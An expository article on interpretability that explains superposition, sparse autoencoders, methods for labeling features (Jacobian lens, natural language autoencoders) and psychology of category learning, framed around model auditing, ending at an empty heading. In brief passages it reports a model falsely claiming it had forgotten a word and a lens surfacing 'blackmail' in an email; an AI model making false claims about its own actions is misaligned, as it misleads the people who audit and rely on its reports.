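# Describing neural network features that have no natural-language label

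## What a network feature is and what it means for one to lack a name

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers called activations. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes one such list for every token. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behavior from its internal computations, usually analyzes activations in terms of features. A feature is a direction, or sometimes a low-dimensional region, in the space of possible activations that carries one piece of information. One feature may track whether a text uses Arabic script, and another whether a line of code contains an error. Researchers normally label each feature with a short phrase. For some features, called unlabeled features, nobody has found a short phrase that predicts when the feature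 is present or what it does. Anyone who has to judge whether a network is safe may still need to describe these features.

Researchers use the word "feature" to mean different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons (individual entries in the list of activations), linear directions and the nodes of circuits among its meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) decided against defining a feature as a property of the input that humans can understand. That definition would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, found to matter for folding but that people might not understand at first. They instead used properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate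 a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description".

### Directions, superposition and dictionaries

Take a network so small that its activation for a token is just two numbers, and suppose it uses three feature directions, each of length one: A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, 0.8). On some token the activation is (3.2, 1.6). That is two parts A and two parts B:

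2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 1.6)

Features A and B are each present with strength 2, and C is absent. Researchers also use "activation" for this strength and say that a feature fires when its strength is above zero.

Three directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so they overlap. Someone who measures A by simple projection (multiply matching coordinates, then add) gets 3.2 instead of 2, because B points partly the same way. This error is called interference, and storing more features than a space has dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition deliberately by training tiny networks to store five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs,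 it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so their interference does little harm. Larger spaces have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Large language models may do the same, but Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. If true, it would explain why single neurons are such poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

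If activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to recover the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations in this form. Its encoder reads an activation x and computes a strength f for each feature in a large dictionary, setting negative values to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds everything up, together with a constant offset b:

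x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts both halves to make one quantity small:

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here the directions have length one, and λ sets how heavily the sum of strengths counts. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, which is what "sparse" means. (A transcoder is a close relative that predicts a network component's output from its input through the same kind of sparse dictionary.)

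In the small example, the activation (3.2, 1.6) also equals 4.4 parts A plus 2 parts C. Both versions reproduce it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 4 with A and B and 6.4 with A and C, so the penalty favors A and B. Now suppose A and B often occur together, and the dictionary has room for another direction. A new direction D, roughly (0.89, 0.45), points along their sum and reproduces the activation alone at a strength of about 3.58. Because this is less than 4, the penalty pushes training toward adding D to the dictionary, even though D blends two things the network represents separately.

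Neither term of the formula measures whether a person can understand the resulting features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and they call the training objective only a proxy for interpretability. They also tried a different sparsity penalty, which improved their proxy measures but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Readable features are therefore a by-product of SAE training, and it would be surprising if every feature were readable.

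### How a feature gets its label

In the standard procedure for labeling a feature, researchers run the network over a large body of text and collect the passages where the feature fires, recording how strongly it fires. They then ask a language model to summarize what the passages share, as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label "mathematics", and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets a label about typos. People sometimes read the passages themselves, but a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Often another language model then scores the label by using it to predict where the feature will fire.

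In one alternative, *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to put it into words, without any example texts. They observe, though, that explaining features still relies mainly on external observation.

Relying on the passages where a feature fires most strongly can mislead, because they can differ from the rest. Bricken and colleagues measured this difference for what they call the Arabic-script feature. Arabic script made up 98 percent of the tokens where the feature fired most strongly, but only 25 percent where it barely fired. A summary of the strongest passages would therefore be wrong about most of the weakest ones. Passages also don't show how the feature affects the network's output.

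### Four reasons a label may be missing

Sometimes the labeler has not looked at enough examples. Bricken and colleagues report features that made no sense to them at first but that they understood after deeper inspection. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python, and it did not fire on typos in English prose, so it was not a general typo feature. After finding that it also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, they settled on errors in code as the label. Someone who had seen only the first few passages would have given it a wrong label or none. The choice of texts can also mislead. The collections from which the same team drew its examples held none of the human–assistant dialogues used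 to finetune Claude, so a feature specific to such dialogues might never have been clearly visible in them.

In other cases a good word exists but the labeler does not know it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) examines a model that predicts protein structures. One of the model's features fires on histidine, a common building block of proteins, but only on a small share of histidines. The selection would look arbitrary to a layperson, but a biochemist would recognize many of them as the histidine in a His-Arg-Asp motif, a short sequence characteristic of the enzymes called kinases. The feature picked out nine of the 23 such motifs in the data, and the histidines it fired on were 114 times as likely as histidines in general to belong to one. Other features in the same model tracked the sites where a protein holds a zinc ion.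 The right description may also be a formula instead of a noun, or there may be no word for the feature in any discipline, which has led some researchers to propose coining new words.

A feature may also have an intelligible description that is too long for a label. The Arabic-script feature is a mild example. Its label is good, since tokens in Arabic script make up only 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. However, the feature doesn't fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different feature fires instead. When the model splits one Arabic character into two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second. An accurate description would have to include these exceptions and probably others. The short label still works because the exceptions are few. If a feature had enough exceptions, no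 short phrase would predict well when it fires, though a page of text might.

Finally, the "feature" may be an artifact of the method rather than a unit of the network. Direction D above is a small example of one way this happens. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to detect words starting with S but misses "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. We shouldn't expect natural language to have a phrase for "words starting with S, except an arbitrary few". Kim and colleagues also describe cases where two features split one concept, such as mathematical terms, with no discernible boundary between them. They set aside features that fire on inputs with no pattern.

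If a feature doesn't reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, that is weak grounds for dismissing it as an artifact, at least when the feature is rare and specific. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the SAE is trained again on the same data with different random starting values. Jedryszek and Crook checked the histidine feature and four zinc features against biological databases, and all five matched, even though they fell below the pair's threshold for reappearing. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that a database match ties a feature to real biology but doesn't show that the model uses it.

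A missing label does not show why a feature lacks one, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the labeler was hasty, they need to read more passages. If they lack a technical term, they need a specialist's help. If the feature takes a long description, they need only the patience to write it. If the feature is an artifact, a better decomposition is needed, and effort spent describing the feature may be wasted.

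### What an auditor wants to know

An auditor, a person or automated system that examines a model for dangerous behavior or dispositions, wants to know when a feature fires, what it causes, whether both answers will hold on untested inputs, and whether the feature could contribute to harm. A name is useful to the auditor only if it helps answer these questions.

Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful only if people can interpret when each feature is active and what changing it does downstream, and the two interpretations agree. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function, so knowing when a feature is active does not establish what it does. The passages that revealed the code-error feature did not show its effects, so the team held the feature's strength at a chosen value while the model ran. When they forced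 it high on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they forced it below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

New inputs matter because an auditor studies a model before or during its use and has to draw conclusions about inputs it will receive later. The same team describes the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", and adds that this requires an analysis that still holds on inputs unlike the ones studied. Encouragingly, their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

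Harm is the hardest of the four, and a label can mislead about it in either direction. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, secrecy and biological weapons, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies differs from being able to lie and from lying. Any model trained on a wide range of text will have such features. A label with no obvious bearing on honesty can also belong to a feature that affects it. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it said it had, though it cannot do this. When they increased the activation of a feature labeled "internal conflicts and dilemmas", the model gave the word and said that it could not forget.

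A label is one way to answer these questions. "Golden Gate Bridge" works well because readers already know the concept and can correctly predict that the feature will fire on an encyclopedia article about the bridge in Russian or Vietnamese, and that amplifying it will make the model talk more about the bridge. When the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. For another feature, a set of examples, a table of measured effects or an equation might support equally good predictions. An auditor can therefore still investigate these questions when a feature has no label.

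Paulo and Belrose go further and question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be stated briefly. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell the inputs that activate it from those that do not. They tested this on 56 features from a language model, trying to pick out the one non-activating text among five without the help of labels. They were right 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. Although the two of them were the human judges and the model was tiny by current standards, the margin over chance is large.

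If they are right, we already understand some features without labels, though in a sense that is narrow for an auditor's purposes. Sorting inputs correctly is evidence about when a feature fires and, if the inputs are new, about whether that pattern continues. It doesn't show what the feature causes or whether it could do harm. An auditor who can recognize a feature but not describe it also can't put that knowledge in a report, and a colleague who wants to check the judgment has to go back to the examples.

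## Checking that a feature really has no name

A long description takes work, so before writing one, a researcher should check that the feature is neither an artifact nor something that already has a good name. It makes sense to test for an artifact first and then try a better labeler. The researcher can then try two newer methods, the Jacobian lens and the activation verbalizer, which use the model itself to produce words.

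### Ruling out an artifact

A good label does not prove that a feature is real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels in the usual way. In many settings, labels for the randomized networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

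The likely reason is that a scrambled network still receives the same vector for every occurrence of a token. A word such as "Tuesday" therefore produces a recognizable pattern in the activations, which an SAE can detect. "Tuesday" is then an accurate label for a regularity in the text that the network never learned. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the label scores fell to near chance.

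Features from the scrambled networks did differ in one respect: they mostly stuck to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on one token, p₂ the share that falls on another, and so on. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the real networks but not of the scrambled ones. An unlabeled feature with low entropy in a late layer is therefore suspect, though it should also be easy to name, since the token can serve as its label. High entropy is less informative, because features from the fresh-random-vector control had it too, and an abstract feature looks the same as a noisy one until someone can say what its tokens have in common.

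Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized the SAE instead. They gave each feature a random starting direction and constrained training so that the feature's cosine similarity with that direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, labels for these features predicted firing almost as accurately as labels for an ordinary SAE's features (0.87 compared with 0.90).

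That near tie is weaker evidence against the SAE than it looks. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions rarely have a similarity above a few hundredths, so the restriction leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained 58 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 79 percent with limited movement and 85 percent with no restriction. When they fixed the encoder at random values, which left training little control over which inputs a feature responds to, only about 30 percent of the features got a label that scored above 0.7.

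Their synthetic experiment is more worrying for unlabeled features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common but most rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. Three kinds recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common, although the reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The other entries in each dictionary presumably helped with reconstruction without matching any single true direction. If SAEs trained on language models behave similarly, some features are hard to label because they are arbitrary mixtures of true directions.

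Retraining the SAE helps only a little, because many features fail to reappear. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30 percent of them. The others may need longer training. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) found that on a small network for modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the features of separate runs kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. A feature that does reappear may still not be genuine, since the sparsity penalty would push every run toward a blend like direction D.

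The evidence is stronger if changing the feature predictably changes the network's output, but this test also needs a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well SAE features could edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its other attributes. The nearly random SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

### Trying a better labeler

A feature that passes these tests may still lack a name because the labeler failed to find one. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical pipeline. They showed GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, at most 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly, then tested the resulting label on 100 passages, half of which activated the feature at varying strengths. Because the labeler saw only the strongest activations but the test included weak ones, a poor score would be unsurprising for a feature like the one for Arabic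 script, whose weak activations look quite different from its strong ones.

One remedy is to draw passages from the whole range of activation strengths and add some that look similar but do not activate the feature. The collection of texts should also include finetuning dialogues. A current frontier model or a specialist can then label the feature. Heap and colleagues also mention an improvement by Choi and colleagues, who generated several labels from different subsets of the strongest examples and kept the one that scored best. With enough candidates, however, one will fit the scoring passages by luck, so the researcher should score the chosen label again on passages that were not used to choose it. Even then, the label may capture only something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to.

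If a candidate label fits a feature's strong activations but not its weak ones, the feature has a name that holds above some threshold, and the researcher can report both the name and the threshold. If the label's score keeps rising as the phrase gets longer, the feature probably has an intelligible description that is too long for a label. But no number of failed labels proves that a name doesn't exist. The researcher can conclude only that a particular labeler, using a particular collection of text, didn't find one.

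### Reading the direction in the model's own vocabulary

A labeler compares passages without looking inside the model. A direction inside a language model may also make certain words in its vocabulary more likely. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built the Jacobian lens to find those words.

Every layer of a language model adds something to each token's activation. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score as the possible next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to an activation from a middle layer. This works poorly in earlier layers, because the remaining layers would normally have transformed the activation before it met W_U. The Jacobian lens estimates that transformation:

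1. Choose a layer ℓ and a token position t in a prompt. Compute how much a tiny change in each number of the activation there would change each number of the last layer's activation, both at position t and at every later position t′. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.

2. Do this for many positions in 1,000 prompts and take the average:

   J_ℓ = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t), over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

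3. Multiply the activation of interest, h, by J_ℓ. This estimates the typical effect of h on the last layer.

4. Rescale the result, multiply it by W_U and turn the scores into probabilities:

   lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The output is a ranked list of tokens. The averaging in step 2 matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output with how the model uses that activation in that particular prompt.

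Suppose an activation h has two numbers, (2, 0), and J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 1.5). The estimate for the last layer is then (1, 3). If W_U uses the first number as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "boat", the Jacobian lens ranks "boat" first, by 3 to 1 (ignoring the rescaling). The logit lens skips J_ℓ and would rank "cat" first, by 2 to 0. To examine a single SAE feature, the researcher replaces h with the feature's direction.

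For each token, the lens also gives the direction at layer ℓ that raises that token's score fastest. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as all the activations that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would.

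They then tested whether this small part affects the model's answers. To get a vector for a concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about it, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part carried a median of only 6 to 7 percent of such a vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When it was about to answer "Soccer", swapping the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby made it answer "Rugby". They repeated such swaps using either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the remainder, scaled to equal size. Swapping along the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five likeliest answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping along the remainder did so in 5 percent of trials, and in none when they held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed.

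A direction can therefore carry most of what a model represents about a concept and contribute almost nothing to what the model can say about it. For an unlabeled feature, this means that a meaningless list of tokens is weak evidence of a meaningless feature. Gurnee and colleagues also sorted SAE features by how sharply their token scores peak, using excess kurtosis:

κ = (average of z⁴) − 3

Here z is how many standard deviations a token's score is from the average. κ is 0 when the scores follow a bell curve and large when a few tokens score very high. A feature for numeric constraints and ranges had a κ of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of the word "limit" in several languages. Even in the layer with the most J-space features, only about 15 percent of the dictionary passed the threshold for lying in the J-space, after the researchers excluded features that merely push the model to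 output a particular next token.

The features outside were mostly syntactic or did bookkeeping. One tracks the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down (κ = 0.3), and another tracks the first digit of a page range in an academic citation (κ = 0.5). The ordinary procedure of reading passages produced clear English descriptions of both, but their top tokens were unrelated to what they appear to track. The lens and the labeler can therefore give different results, and a researcher needs both.

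Whether a property's name appears in the lens also depends on the task. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and swapping them changed the answer. A researcher who has a guess about what an unlabeled feature tracks can ask the model a question that requires that information and then apply the lens again.

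The largest limitation is that the lens can return only single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in this model's vocabulary, so the lens shows "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. The template lens covers a fixed list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for other words and corrected for correlations between dimensions. This lens did return "blackmail", but it can find only words on the list, and some words ranked high in transcripts where they were irrelevant. The oracle lens uses a model trained to propose whole phrases. At an innocuous word in an email's sign-off, it returned "blackmail him by revealing", though its phrases together explained only 31 percent of the variance,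 after a similar correction for correlations. Neither lens would find a concept that no existing phrase expresses.

The lens also ranks tokens for any direction, including a random one. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. In later layers, Gurnee and colleagues still found lists they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether those were noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognize. Comparing a feature's κ with that of random directions at least shows whether its list differs from what a random direction would produce.

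### Asking another model for a description

Methods that produce free text aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary. One is the activation oracle, a language model that takes in an activation and answers questions about it, such as which language the text is in. Researchers usually train oracles on activations for which they already know the answers, but nobody knows the answers for an unlabeled feature. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewording shifted their scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

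Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, needs neither questions nor known answers. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h in the place where a token would normally enter, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor receives only this text and turns it back into an activation, ĥ. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖². They hope that if the activation can be rebuilt from the text, the text must contain the information that was in the activation.

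Nothing in this objective favors readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Two additions prevent this. The first is a warm start: before the main training, both parts practice on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The second is a penalty during the main training, which uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer's reward is roughly

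reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets how much this counts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

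The descriptions can help researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more often right when they described the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions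 for themes and check them by other methods.

The verbalizer could also miss a single unlabeled feature, because it describes a whole activation, in which many features are present at once. Its descriptions leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained. A weak feature could fall entirely within that remainder, and omitting it from the text would barely affect the training objective. A researcher could remove the feature from many activations and look for a recurring difference between the descriptions before and after. Such a difference would suggest a candidate name, provided that the verbalizer's words mean what they appear to mean.

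Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text must identify an activation for the activation to be rebuilt from it, but that the text can do this without describing the activation correctly. For example, if a verbalizer always writes "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, and the reconstructor has learned the same swap, reconstruction is perfect even though every description is wrong.

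They are right about the objective, so we need other evidence that the descriptions are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely. But the imaginary verbalizer would also pass these tests, because translating its incorrect "dog" as "chien" preserves the error.

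Editing a description is a better test. After Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first line of a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse" throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. The imaginary verbalizer would fail this test. If the model represents a cat and the description has "dog", changing the description to "cat" would push the model toward dogs, the opposite of the intended effect.

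Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link, but they question how much can be inferred from it. In another test, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers. The state behind this could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition toward certain outputs. An auditor who wants to know what the model will do under different instructions needs to determine which it is, though this may not be necessary for predicting only the model's next answer.

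A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, strengthens the objection. The experimenters had Claude write deliberately false summaries for the warm start. After the full training, the resulting verbalizer reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained one. But a newer Claude model rated only 0.7 percent of its statements as true when checking them against the original passages. The normal verbalizer's share of true statements also fell during training, from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end.

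These figures are worse than Anthropic's. For the Claude Opus 4.6 verbalizer, 64 percent of statements about themes were true, compared with 28 percent about named entities and 24 percent about details. The decline may be specific to a small model and a small training set. Training did remove some uninformative content. When the experimenters had Claude end every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, because a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help tell them apart.

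In the replication, even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and a verbalizer that wrote only about the end of the passage still reached 0.67. False text may therefore score well because a few true words account for most of the score. If so, training barely constrains the rest of the description, and good reconstruction is no reason to trust a candidate name for an unlabeled feature that comes from that part.

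A tool that always returns words cannot by itself show that a feature has a name. The verbalizer produces fluent paragraphs even for a random vector, just as a labeler returns some phrase for 15 unrelated passages. One control is to run the tool on random directions of the same length as the feature's and check whether its answers for the real feature are more consistent across attempts. A phrase that recurs more consistently than the answers for random directions is a hypothesis, and it still has to predict where the feature fires on new passages. If no phrase does recur this way, the researcher can report which tools and texts failed to produce a name and describe the feature by other means.

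## How people learn a category from examples

Someone who cannot name a category can still teach it by showing examples. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for over sixty years. They usually invent a category that has no name, show people items one at a time, and then test them on new items. Psychologists have three main accounts of what people learn. In rule accounts, people learn a condition that members must meet, such as being red and square. In prototype accounts, they form an average of the members. In exemplar accounts, they remember the examples and judge a new item by how closely it resembles them.

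### Rules, prototypes and remembered examples

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects that varied in shape, color and size, with two possibilities for each. Four objects belonged to category A and four to category B. There are 70 ways to divide the objects like this, but only six logically distinct types (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996, *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*). In Type I, one dimension determines the category, so A might contain the squares and B the triangles. In Type II, two dimensions matter, so A might contain black squares and white triangles. Types III, IV and V amount to a one-dimensional rule with exceptions. Type VI has no rule much shorter than a list of the members.

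People learned Type I fastest, followed by Type II, then Types III to V at about the same speed, and finally Type VI. Type II was surprisingly easy. A black square and a white triangle belong to the same category even though they differ in both color and shape, the two properties that matter, so anyone learning purely by resemblance should struggle. People apparently noticed that they could ignore size. According to *Pigeon category learning* (2019), psychologists have since treated good performance on Type II as the hallmark of rule use.

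The classic evidence for prototypes comes from experiments with dot patterns. Researchers make distorted copies of a few original patterns by shifting the dots. In a version distributed by Psychology Software Tools, people practice sorting copies of three originals until they make no errors, then take a test. In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, Posner and Keele (1968) found that people could classify the originals, which they had never seen, more easily than other new patterns from the same categories. People who had learned from more varied copies were also better at classifying new, badly distorted ones.

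Posner and Keele could not tell whether people formed the average during learning or only when they first saw the original. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people need not form an average. The original closely resembles many of the remembered copies and few members of other categories, so comparing it with remembered examples is enough to classify it well. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, built a simulation that likewise stores every experience separately and produces an abstract concept only when a new item activates all the stored traces at once.

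To separate the two accounts, Medin and Schaffer designed categories in which an item close to the average had the wrong neighbors. Their cards showed geometric forms that varied in color, form, size and number. Writing each card as four digits, the categories were:

- A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The prototype of A is 1111, because 1 is the more common value in every position. Card 1110 matches it in three positions and card 1010 in only two, so a prototype account predicts that 1110 is at least as easy to learn. But 1010 differs by one digit from two other cards in A and none in B, while 1110 differs by one digit from one other card in A and two in B. An exemplar account therefore predicts that 1010 is easier. The 32 participants made an average of 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010.

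When Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with simple drawings of faces, the difference in errors was smaller (5.5 and 4.2) and not statistically reliable for the whole group. Only 14 of the 32 participants mastered the task, but all 14 responded faster to face 1010. The case against prototypes is weaker across all the items together, because in the final test with the cards, the exemplar model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's choices, compared with 0.79 for a general model that included prototype theories.

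It is also uncertain how far such results apply outside the laboratory. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Big Book of Concepts*, the psychologist Gregory Murphy argues in the book that ordinary categories have many members and a rich structure, and that people learn them more easily than the contrived ones in experiments. He also thinks exemplar theory has trouble explaining how infants learn concepts and how people use concepts to draw inferences.

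### The generalized context model

Nosofsky developed Medin and Schaffer's idea into the generalized context model, which predicts how likely a person is to put a new item in each category. The first step is to convert the distance d between the new item and each remembered example into a similarity:

s = exp(−c·d)

Similarity is 1 for identical items and falls toward 0 as distance grows. The constant c sets how quickly it falls, and so how finely the person distinguishes items. The probability of choosing category A is then

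P(A) = (summed similarity to A's examples) / (summed similarity to all examples)

Suppose categories A and B have two examples each. The new item is at distances 1 and 2 from A's examples and 2 and 3 from B's, and c = 1. Its similarities to A's examples are 0.368 and 0.135, totaling 0.503. Its similarities to B's are 0.135 and 0.050, totaling 0.185. The probability of choosing A is 0.503 / 0.688, or about 0.73. With c = 3, the nearest example accounts for most of the total similarity, and the probability rises to 0.95.

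Distance is itself a weighted sum of the differences on each dimension:

d = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

The weights represent attention and add up to 1. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* points out that this combination of formulas makes similarities multiply across dimensions, as Medin and Schaffer had proposed. One large difference can therefore outweigh many resemblances. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which nobody would classify as a person even though it looks like one in many ways.

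The attention weights also explain why Type II is easy. Suppose the model attends equally to all dimensions, and a mismatch on any one multiplies similarity by 0.2. In Type II, an item's similarities to the four members of its own category, including itself, are 1, 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, which add up to 1.248. Its similarities to all eight items add up to 1.728, so the model chooses correctly with probability 0.72. In Type IV, where, for example, an item belongs to A if it has at least two of the properties black, square and large, the average probability of a correct choice is 0.79. Based on resemblance alone, Type II should therefore be harder than Type IV.

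If the learner stops attending to size in Type II and divides that attention between shape and color, the weight on each grows by half. A mismatch on either one then multiplies similarity by 0.2 to the power of 1.5, or about 0.09, and the probability of a correct choice rises to 0.85. A learner cannot do the same in Type IV, because all three dimensions matter.

If this explanation is right, Type II should lose its advantage when people find it hard to attend to one dimension at a time. Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this with colors that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people tend to perceive as a whole. They assigned 48 students to each of the six types. The order from easiest to hardest was now I, IV, III, V, II, VI, although the difference between V and II was not statistically significant. An exemplar model that can learn how much weight to give each dimension fitted the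 results best when its rate of learning those weights was zero. The students learned every type more slowly than people had in earlier experiments, so difficulty telling the colors apart may have contributed to the change in order.

A learner can therefore miss a simple rule because the examples make it hard to pick out the dimensions the rule uses. Success at a rule-like task also does not prove that the learner has a rule in mind, since a model that stores only examples and attention weights makes the same predictions.

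### Categories that people can learn but not state

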